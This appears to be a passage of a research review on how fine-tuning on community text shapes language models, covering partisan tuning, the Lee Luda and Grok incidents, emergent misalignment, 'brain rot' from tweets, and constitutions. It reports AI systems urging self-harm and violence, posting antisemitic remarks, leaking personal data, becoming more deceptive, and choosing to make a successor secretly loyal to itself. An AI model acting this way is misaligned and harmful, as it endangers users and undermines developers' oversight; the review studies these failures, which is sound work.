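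Showing a model examples of a community's writing seems less reliable than tuning the model on them. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, gave models the comment histories of Reddit users and had them write each user's next comment. The models' comments expressed too little joy and too much anger, perhaps because the models defaulted to a generic Reddit tone.

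### Political leaning

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on 4.7 million tweets by US Democrats and another on the same number by Republicans. They then prompted both copies with "Dr. Fauci is a", referring to a leading public health official in the US response to COVID-19. The Democratic copy's most likely next word was "hero" (10.4% probability). The Republican copy's was "liar" (3.0%), closely followed by "joke" (2.7%) and "hero" (2.1%). This spread reflected Republicans' divided views of Fauci. Sampling at a low temperature would hide that division, because the model would write "liar" nearly every time.

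The two copies also predicted how the parties differ in a national survey. For 30 people and groups, from Joe Biden to big business, Jiang and colleagues compared the sentiment of the copies' sentences to guess which party rates that person or group more warmly. The guesses were right 97% of the time, but averaging the sentiment of real tweets that mention each name (for people, the surname) was right 93% of the time, so the copies got only about one more item right. The copies were also trained on each tweet ten times, and in one check 65% to 70% of the tweets they generated appeared in the training data, so they often repeated members' own words.

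The researchers left out anyone who followed politicians from both parties, and they counted a user as a Democrat only if that user followed at least six Democratic politicians. The resulting models therefore represent committed partisans, who are presumably more hostile to the other side than most voters are.

That hostility can become part of how a model writes about outsiders in general. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, fine-tuned several small models on partisan tweets and had them complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". The prompts didn't specify who "they" were. Before tuning, the odds that a sentence was negative were 1.8 times as high for "They are" as for "We are", and after tuning they were 6.5 times as high. Positive sentences became rarer after both openings, but less so after "We are". One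 model tuned on Republican tweets completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America", and one tuned on Democratic tweets completed it with "just as despicable as Trump supporters".

The researchers could undo this by changing the data. They removed both the sentences that praised "us" and those that attacked "them" from the tweets, then tuned GPT-2 again. The resulting model was about as biased as before any tuning on tweets, or less. This filter probably worked better than DialoGPT's, which screened for bad words, because it targeted the trait that the researchers wanted to remove. But when Hu and colleagues removed only half of these sentences, the bias stayed nearly as strong as with the full data.

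A model's stated positions may move less than its hostility does. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news and social media text with a known political slant. It measured their positions with the Political Compass, a questionnaire with a social and an economic axis, each running from −10 to 10. Most of the shifts were small. Social media text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social axis and 0.61 on the economic one, while news moved it by 0.64 and 0.90. The researchers suspect that this reflects subject matter, because people on social media argue about culture while the news more often covers the economy. If so, a model takes its politics mainly from the topics that a community argues about.

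Some experiments that seem to show a community's influence partly reflect how its posts were selected and prepared. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, tuned models to lean right with posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and to lean left with posts from Democratic subreddits. Training on the raw posts did not work well, so they had a larger model, Llama3-70B, select posts with a clear political message and write a question for each to answer. This moved the models in the intended directions, but their arguments were poor. Asked whether controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, one replied, "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy."

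To get better arguments, Agiza and colleagues had Llama3-70B write the replies as well, one in line with the chosen ideology and one against it, and used the pairs as preference data. The models trained on these pairs write in fluent paragraphs and lean clearly to one side. But the posts now served only as starting points, and the replies were Llama's imitations of conservative and liberal arguments. The results are therefore good evidence that a developer can cheaply give a model a political leaning, but weak evidence about what a model would learn from Truth Social.

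### Replies taken from private chats

Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, carried imitation further than any of these models. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month and caused a scandal in January 2021 with vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist replies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarizes what the country's privacy regulator found about its design. The developer, Scatter Lab, trained the chatbot's algorithms on 9.4 billion messages that 600,000 people had exchanged on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Scatter Lab had collected these messages through two of its other apps, one of which gave dating advice to people who submitted their chats. The chatbot answered users by choosing from a database of 100 million real messages by women in their twenties.

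The chatbot imitated its community about as literally as possible, because its replies were messages that members of the group had written. A hostile reply need not have been hostile when a member first sent it. For example, "I can't stand them" could be about a pair of shoes in one chat and about a minority in the next.

Scatter Lab had not removed or encrypted names, phone numbers or addresses. According to Kim (2021) in the Korea Times, the chatbot gave users names, addresses and bank account numbers in its answers. It is normal to send your account number to a boyfriend who owes you for dinner but not to a stranger, and nothing in the message itself marks the difference. A model that copies messages learns what people say, but their reasons for saying it to one person and not another are mostly missing from the text. Forum replies carry less of this risk because people wrote them for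 strangers to read.

In April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,900. It found that a clause about "new service development" in the apps' terms was not consent, because users could not have guessed that their private chats would end up in a chatbot. Users also brought a class action, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a June 2025 judgment that is under appeal.

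### Mirroring on instruction

A chatbot can also take on its users' tone without any new training. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people on the social network X when they tag it in a post. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), the new version told Grok, among other things, not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, recommended Hitler as the right person to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took Grok offline for a time.

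Four days later, the Grok account posted an explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces. According to the explanation, xAI had experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its response. Two others told it to reply like a human and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. These lines reportedly led Grok to prioritize the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over answering responsibly or refusing.

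Fine-tuning changes the model's weights θ, which determine the probability π_θ(y | x) of a reply y to an input x. An instruction s leaves θ unchanged and adds to the input, so the model replies according to π_θ(y | s, x). A developer can therefore restore the old behavior immediately by deleting a bad instruction, while a habit learned from replies stays in the weights until further training removes it.

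Mirroring individual users is also different from imitating a whole community. A model that matched the users of X as a whole would produce some extremist replies, but only about as often as those users do. Grok was told to match the author of whatever post it was replying to, which let the most extreme person in a thread set the tone. Musk said the problem was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

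The explanation comes from the company responsible, which had good reason to prefer a cause it could fix by editing a few lines. It also doesn't show how much each line contributed. Experts who spoke to Czopek thought that Grok's training, which included posts from X, had probably played a part as well. The two accounts are compatible, because an instruction to reflect the tone of a post can only work on a model that has already learned how people who write such posts answer one another. GPT-3, similarly, started agreeing with the offensive comments in a Reddit thread when given only the thread.

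## Do models also take on a community's mistakes?

A model that matches a forum gives its members' wrong answers about as often as they do, although sampling at a low temperature can suppress scattered errors. Whether learning those answers also harms the model in other areas is less clear. For example, training on a renters' forum full of bad legal advice might also make a model worse at arithmetic or more willing to help people commit fraud. Training on deliberately wrong answers can have effects like this. Ordinary human mistakes seem much less dangerous, but training on human text can damage a model even when the text contains no mistakes.

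### Bad advice that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when people then asked the model about other things, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* when narrow training on bad answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

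*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that bad advice has the same effect. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and then write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 unrelated questions. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user needed money fast, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

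To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features. One feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. They call this feature a "toxic persona". On their account, training on bad advice teaches the model to play a bad character, and the model then answers other questions as that character too.

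Others doubt that a single persona explains the effect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the harm is greatest on prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and harm averaged −0.73. When they presented the same content as code instead of advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the length of the training replies can also change the result. The effect varies widely between models too. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on the same 13 data sets and measured how far each moved toward the worst possible behavior, on a scale where 1 is the worst. The models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565.

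On a renters' forum, people ask for and get advice, which is the format that spreads misalignment most easily. So if honest mistakes had the same effect as deliberate ones, forum data would be risky to train on.

### Honest mistakes

The wrong answers in these experiments came from a model under instructions to be wrong, whereas forum members mostly give wrong answers because they don't know better. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code that people had written. They used three pairs of good and bad data:

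| Subject | Good examples | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 3,516 high-quality answers | 5,039 low-quality answers |
| General questions | 6,000 benign questions and answers | 1,876 with missing context or content that broke OpenAI's rules |
| Code | 6,000 secure functions | 6,000 functions with security flaws |

They also used several harmless collections of code and math. Because some of the code had no accompanying request, they had GPT-4o write one.

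Misalignment scores rose on both good and bad data, sometimes after only 5 to 10 training steps, and incoherent replies became more common as well. Among models that gave few incoherent replies (under 5%, or under 15% by a looser definition), misalignment was below 1% for every data set. The bad data produced slightly higher scores on average, but not consistently. The toxic-persona feature was not very active in either case.

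Wang and colleagues think the models were producing "garbled and spicy responses", a few of which were coherent and nasty enough to count as misaligned. One model trained on harmless Python functions gave misaligned replies 2% of the time and incoherent ones 8% of the time. Asked how to keep a neighbor off the lawn, it gave the bad but hardly evil advice to ask politely, then put up a sign, and finally urinate on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance".

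The figure of under 1% is only partly reassuring. Incoherence appeared so early in training that the models that passed the filter may not have learned much from the data. Also, the bad general questions were bad for reasons other than wrong answers, such as referring to a graph that the model couldn't see. The math answers come closest to ordinary forum mistakes, but they cover only one subject. Still, the good and bad data didn't produce clearly different models, as they should have if honest mistakes had even roughly the same effect as deliberate ones.

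### Replies the model would not have written

What the good and bad data had in common was that people wrote them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the trouble comes from *off-policy data*, meaning training replies that the model itself would have been unlikely to write. (A model's "policy" is its way of choosing what to write.)

The loss function could cause this. If the model gives the next token a probability p, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. A token with 90% probability gets a push of 0.1, while one with 1% probability gets a push of 0.99, about ten times as strong. "They always fold once the papers arrive" gives a tenant much the same information as "Landlords often settle after receiving court papers". But if the model would never have used the first wording, much of the training goes into changing how it writes, and those changes can affect its replies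 on every other subject.

To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o minimally rewrite four of their human data sets. Many of the changes were hard to spot at a glance, yet models trained on the rewritten versions were less incoherent and less misaligned. This fits the off-policy explanation well but doesn't quite prove it, because even a light rewrite may also fix sloppy sentences or small errors.

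Other experiments show that the way a correct answer is written can greatly affect how well a model trained on it performs. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, had larger models answer the same questions in several ways, then trained smaller models on each version. A Qwen model scored 45.7% on a test of software tool use after training on one version and 33.9% after training on another. The larger models were given the correct solutions, so wrong answers probably explain little of that gap. On two of the math tests, though, scores from the best and worst versions differed by less than two points.

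Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, studied what models lose when they learn something new. They trained small models on a larger model's answers, on their own correct answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps learning from fresh attempts. Reinforcement learning did the least damage to other abilities, including safety. Training on the model's own answers did considerably less damage when the researchers collected new answers before each pass through the data, but collecting them only once, at the start, was not enough.

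Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that off-policy data is the main cause of lost abilities. They reran some of these comparisons with smaller training steps and fewer examples per step. In the case where Chen and colleagues had seen fine-tuning do the most damage, this gentler fine-tuning learned as much as reinforcement learning did, with essentially no loss elsewhere. In another case, it gained 1.03 percentage points less on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities. So at least some of the damage blamed on off-policy data comes from training too aggressively.

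This probably isn't enough to dismiss the OpenAI result. Wang and colleagues also varied the step size and the number of examples per step, which changed how soon the incoherence appeared but not its general character. Joshi and colleagues measured test scores, and a model could keep its scores while its conversation becomes strange. None of these experiments compared human replies with rewritten ones under the gentler settings, which would be the obvious next test.

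Wang and colleagues think human data might still cause true emergent misalignment if the data is more clearly malicious, or if the model has had no reinforcement learning before fine-tuning.

They also got a different result from a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. Even before fine-tuning, 7% of its replies were misaligned, and in about half of those it recommended suicide to someone with an ordinary problem. After fine-tuning on harmless human data, its misalignment score was up to three times as high, and this time the replies were coherent. The misaligned replies were mostly of the same kinds as before, whereas fine-tuning on deliberately bad advice produced many new kinds. Human data therefore seems to have amplified an existing weakness. The researchers don't know whether other slightly misaligned models would react the same way, but a developer who plans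 to tune an unrestricted model on forum replies should not rely on the result for ordinary GPT-4o.

### Short, popular tweets

Community text can also weaken a model's abilities even when it isn't wrong. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four small models on Twitter posts. Unlike the replies used in fine-tuning, these posts were not paired with questions.

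The researchers defined junk as tweets of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. For comparison, they used tweets of more than 100 tokens with no response. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens. They then gave every model, including a copy not trained on any tweets, the same short course of instruction tuning.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four models. The reasoning test uses school science questions that the model has to work through step by step. The long-text test requires it to find and combine information in a long passage. Risk measures how far the model goes along with harmful requests, so a lower score is better.

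| Added training text | Reasoning | Long text | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Ordinary web text | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |

The model generally did worse as the share of junk in its training data rose, though risk stopped rising at 50% junk. But some of the harm was not caused by junk. Training on long, unpopular tweets alone lowered the model's reasoning score by 5.1 points, about a quarter of the 20 points it lost with junk, and ordinary web text lowered it by 10.6 points. Random tweets, which are closer to what a developer would collect without a filter, did more harm than the long, unpopular ones on all three tests.

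The quality of the tweets may hardly matter for safety. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets into low-quality posts (clickbait and misinformation) and high-quality posts (thoughtful or informative). Training on the low-quality tweets raised the risk score from 61.4 to 84.4, and training on the high-quality tweets raised it to 83.8. The reasoning score fell only with the low-quality tweets, to 67.7, and a mixture with 20% high-quality tweets was enough to prevent the drop.

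On a personality questionnaire about dark traits, Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on the popular junk, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the long, unpopular tweets. The score of Qwen 2.5 7B, another of the four models, went from 0.5 to 1.1. Its reasoning score also fell less than Llama's, from 88.1 to 83.5 after junk.

When Llama got a science question wrong after training on junk, it was usually because it hadn't worked through the problem. In 74.8% of these failures, it gave an answer with no reasoning. The figure was 29.8% after training on tweets that were short but not necessarily popular, so length isn't the whole explanation. Popular tweets were angrier and more negative than the comparison tweets, but the researchers could not tell whether this caused the damage.

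Skipping the reasoning looks more like a stylistic habit than a mistake learned from the tweets. People don't show their reasoning in tweets, and a model that learns to write like them may stop showing its own. Six rounds of criticism from a stronger model brought the skipping back to roughly its original level. When Llama criticized its own answers, it skipped the reasoning less often but ended up with even more errors.

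Further training repaired only part of the damage. The researchers trained the junk-trained model on 50,000 instruction examples, which had 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. It was still 17.3 points worse on reasoning, 9 points worse on long text and 17.4 points worse on risk. Preventing damage by making the training steps a tenth of the size worked better. The model then scored 87.6 on long text after junk training instead of 71.0, although it also learned the tweets less well.

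The main experiment used tweets chosen by length and popularity, and the second mixed misinformation with clickbait and boasting, so neither isolates the effect of false statements on a model. The more relevant lesson for a forum is that training on short replies without reasons could teach a model to stop reasoning, even if every reply is correct.

### Correct answers the model did not know

Training on correct replies can also cause errors. For example, a forum member may know that a particular county court closes at noon on Fridays and say so in a reply. If the model has never seen this fact, training on the reply might teach it to state things it doesn't know.

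In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with simple factual questions, such as where a town is. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts did no harm, because it had barely learned them. With longer training it did learn them, and its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula fits the results well:

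accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K is the number of known facts that the model has learned to answer in training, as a share of all the training facts, and U is the same for unknown facts. Suppose half the training facts are unknown. Once the model has learned all the known ones, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6%. If it goes on to learn all the unknown ones, accuracy drops to 36.4%.

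In the most extreme case, the researchers trained the model only on facts it didn't know. Its accuracy on separate facts that it had reliably known was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. With a natural mixture of known and unknown facts, accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 95.5%. Training for a few passes on a local detail that appears in one or two forum replies is therefore unlikely to do much harm.

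The two main explanations for the damage are that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows, and that new facts interfere with similar old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by teaching a small Qwen model which country each invented place was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Both kinds were equally new to the model, so a habit of answering regardless should have developed equally with both.

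After the model had learned a million realistic names, its accuracy on real places it had known was 39 points below its peak, compared with at most 4 points after a million codes. Names that were partly code fell in between. The model forgot more when its internal representations of the new names were closer to those of real cities. By this account, teaching a model one state's deposit deadline could disturb what it knows about another's, because the two questions are so similar.

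The same researchers penalized the model when its predictions moved away from those of an earlier copy. In their main experiment, this cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few known facts late in training also helps. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that mixing old facts into the training data only partly solved the problem.

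But Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model used to answer correctly. A tenant may also ask about something the model never knew, and then it should say that it doesn't know. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* summarizes earlier work suggesting that tuned models answer such questions by imitating the replies they saw for unknown facts in training. If those replies were all confident, the model is likely to be confident too. So although interference seems to explain why models forget facts, they may still invent answers because training has taught them to answer even when they don't know.

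### Telling the kinds of damage apart

Tuning a model on the renters' forum can make it worse in different ways. It may repeat members' false claim that a landlord has 60 days to return a deposit, a factual error the developer can fix by correcting the replies that contain it. It may lose a skill, such as adding up a list of deductions, and correcting the forum's legal advice won't restore that. It may also become less safe and help a landlord forge a cleaning receipt, even if every training reply was harmless.

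These problems are easy to confuse if you see only the model's replies. A wrong deadline could come from the forum, or training on something similar could have overwritten the right one. A garbled reply can look malicious. Domingues and colleagues therefore test ability, coherence and refusals separately from bad behavior. They treat a rise in misalignment with caution if the model has also lost more than five points on tests of ability. Ministral 3 14B, the most misaligned model in their comparison, had lost 6.7 points, so some of its apparent misbehavior may be incompetence.

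A single misalignment score can also miss a change. Models trained on one set of bad math answers scored zero for misalignment on the eight questions that researchers use most often. But in more specific tests, their rate of deception had risen 31% of the way from its original level to the worst possible level. Wang and colleagues' figure of under 1% for human data is also a single overall score, from 44 questions, so it might miss a similar change.

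## What do demonstrations of an ideal assistant teach, and whose ideal is it?

Demonstrations mostly teach a model how to answer, and a thousand of them can be enough. The people who select the replies or instruct the writers decide what a good answer looks like. They are usually a small group, even when a large community writes most of the text.

### How community posts became assistant replies

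In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples and called the result LIMA. They wanted the replies in those examples to read as if one helpful AI assistant had written them all, although three-quarters of the examples came from community websites.

| Source | Examples | Average reply length (tokens) | Share of all reply text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 400 | 527 | 31% |
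| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | 1% |
| The researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |

The researchers wrote 200 examples by hand, according to the paper's breakdown by source, although its introduction gives the number as 250. The other 50 came from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks such as paraphrasing, and the researchers lightly edited some of them to match their own style. The replies they wrote themselves made up only about a tenth of the total reply length, while wikiHow supplied more than half.

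Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer communities whose members vote answers up or down. Zhou and colleagues dropped five niche communities and sampled from the rest at a temperature of 3. Developers make the same adjustment when sampling a model's replies. A temperature above 1 makes the communities' shares more even. At 3, a community with 1,000 times as many questions as another would supply only ten times as many examples, because ten is the cube root of 1,000.

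From each community, the researchers took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone. They kept the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. Automatic filters then removed answers with fewer than 1,200 or more than 4,096 characters, answers in the first person ("I", "my"), and answers that referred to other answers. The researchers also removed links and images.

These rules remove much of what ties an answer to its author and its thread. A first-person answer often reports experiences that a model hasn't had, and "as mentioned above" means nothing to a reader who sees only one reply. But the rules also remove some good assistance. The forum member's reply to the tenant with the missing deposit is too short, at 111 characters. The assistant's reply to the same tenant is also too short, at about 330 characters, and it uses the first person ("I can be more exact").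 The rules keep long, impersonal explanations but exclude a short reply that asks which state the tenant lives in.

wikiHow needed less work because its how-to articles are already impersonal and its moderators are strict. The researchers used an article's title as the prompt and its text as the reply, and changed the usual opening, "This article", to "The following answer".

Zhou and colleagues found that witty or sarcastic comments on Reddit often get more votes than informative ones, so they picked examples by hand instead of setting a minimum score. All 150 came from WritingPrompts, a forum where one user posts the premise of a story and others write it. Those replies are meant to entertain, so a popular one is likely to be good.

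A smaller Llama model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored 0.5 points higher for helpfulness than a copy trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones, with ChatGPT grading the replies on a scale from 1 to 6. Both sets came from the same communities, so selection alone produced the difference. But the filters changed the answers' scores, length and style together, and it isn't clear which change helped. The grader was also an assistant model, which may favor replies that resemble its own. Training on up to 16 times as many filtered answers brought no further improvement.

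### What a thousand examples can teach

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. They call this the *Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. The results for LIMA, the model they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, fit it fairly well. Those examples can't have covered much of what people might ask, yet in a sample of 50 replies, 44 did what the prompt asked and half were excellent. The hypothesis also fits the evidence from Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuning teaches a model new facts only slowly.

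None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange, and in six of ten test conversations the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 longer conversations, 20 of them adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads, raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so LIMA presumably had most of that ability already.

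A model's replies can also improve while its predictions of what people write get worse. As LIMA's training continued, its perplexity on unseen Stack Exchange answers got worse, but ChatGPT gave its replies higher grades. Ouyang and colleagues saw something similar with InstructGPT. After one pass through the demonstrations, their model became worse at predicting unseen ones, but human judges preferred the versions with more training. With Meena, the chatbot that learned from social media, prediction and replies had improved together.

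One likely reason is that repeated training makes a model too sure of particular wordings. That raises the loss whenever a person phrases things differently, but it does little harm when the model writes its own reply. A developer trying to imitate the user community would stop training when the model predicts best, which for LIMA and InstructGPT would have produced a worse assistant.

A thousand examples also leave a lot of the pretrained model in place. One test prompt came from someone who wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog. LIMA replied, "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before", and explained how to give it. The filter had removed first-person answers from the Stack Exchange data, so the first-person phrasing probably came from forum text in pretraining. The training data included 13 harmful or hostile prompts with careful full or partial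 refusals. After training, LIMA gave safe replies to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

### Paid contractors and volunteers

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and rank replies. They selected the contractors partly for their skill at recognizing sensitive content and partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a practice task. During the project, the researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The resulting data included demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000.

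An ideal can change as it passes from researchers to contractors to model. InstructGPT's researchers told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", or honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there is no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and density. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect that contractors tended to reward hedging and that the reward model learned this preference. Forum answers would have had the opposite problem, because many posters would have been sure of the outcome.

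The standard also changed between training and testing. In training, contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even if a request might be harmful. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers ultimately cared more about those. The researchers left the hard decisions about refusing requests for later work.

The open project OpenAssistant relied on volunteers instead. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) describes how more than 13,500 people wrote and rated 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The same person could write one message as a user and the next as an ideal assistant. Volunteers were supposed to vary their phrasing and politeness when writing as users, but as the assistant they had to stay polite even when insulted, check facts against credible sources and keep a consistent tone.

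Volunteers also ranked replies. Under the guidelines, they had to set aside their personal beliefs and rank an honest "I don't know" below a correct answer but above a wrong one. Kilcher and colleagues report that models trained on the volunteers' data followed the guidelines quite consistently. Reflection AI later used the same order in its rewards, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

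Some volunteers pasted in replies from ChatGPT. The project banned people it caught and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model", but it could not find every case. The data may therefore partly reflect OpenAI's idea of an ideal assistant.

### From a written ideal to training data

Since then, developers have written much fuller descriptions of the assistant they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It has about 20,000 words, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the summary of Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*. OpenAI's Model Spec is a comparable document.

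Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data. Claude writes material that helps later models learn the constitution, conversations where it might matter, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), speaking only for himself, considers creating and grading training data a more important use of such documents than giving them to a model as instructions.

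For the tenant's question, a model might invent a tenant who wants a deposit back and draft several replies. It would then use the constitution to rank a reply that explains why the deadline varies above one that guesses a number. The best reply can serve as a demonstration, and the ranking as preference data, without the need for a real tenant or a paid writer.

The constitution works here somewhat like an instruction s, which makes a model reply according to π_θ(y | s, x). Training on the results moves π_θ(y | x), the model's behavior without the instruction, in the same direction. The model can also learn the text itself. In late 2025, before Anthropic had published the constitution, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that Askell soon confirmed that Anthropic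 had used the document in training. A model that can recite a document doesn't necessarily follow it, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may fall short of the constitution.

The constitution mostly explains reasons and has few absolute rules. In it, Askell and colleagues argue that training even a narrow behavior often changes a model's broader idea of what it is. For example, they say that a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about people. This resembles the "toxic persona" account of emergent misalignment, in which training on bad car advice teaches a model to play a bad character. If that account is right, a model trained to give evasive advice could also learn to play an evasive character.

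OpenAssistant's guidelines had a similar rule. On high-risk topics, including law, the assistant had to say that nobody should act on its reply without a professional's opinion. It would therefore tell a tenant who was owed a few hundred dollars to consult a lawyer before acting. Askell and colleagues compare their ideal to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge, who speaks frankly about your situation and knows when to refer you to someone else. Both documents describe a helpful, honest assistant, but following them would lead to noticeably different replies.

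*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that descriptions of good behavior can change a model. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For one model, about 1% of the training text consisted of invented articles, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. They then gave each model scenarios with two options, such as one in which an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

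The model trained on ordinary data chose the bad option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. Those documents covered scenarios similar to the test questions, which makes the result less impressive, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents. Removing most text about AI lowered the rates less, to 31% and 22% respectively.

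The difference also persisted after all the models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the added documents chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

Documents about badly behaved AI had a weaker effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the related questions and making no difference on the others. After the later training, the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues also tested models on choices between two options, which show what a model expects an AI assistant to do. A model could choose well in these tests and still behave badly in a long conversation. The experiment supports the idea behind training on a constitution, but it didn't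 test Anthropic's document or method.

### The objection that a few people set the ideal

Amanda Askell, the first author of the 2021 proposal for helpful, honest and harmless assistants, leads the team that shapes Claude's character (Valentine, 2026, *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*). According to the note on authorship in Claude's constitution (reproduced in Currier, 2026), Askell wrote most of the text and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. The note also lists three other main contributors and credits several Claude models.

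Many people object to so few authors having so much influence. Sibarium (2026) made this objection in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, published in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. The headline suggests a challenge: why should millions of people get an assistant with the authors' morals if the authors don't think morality is objective?

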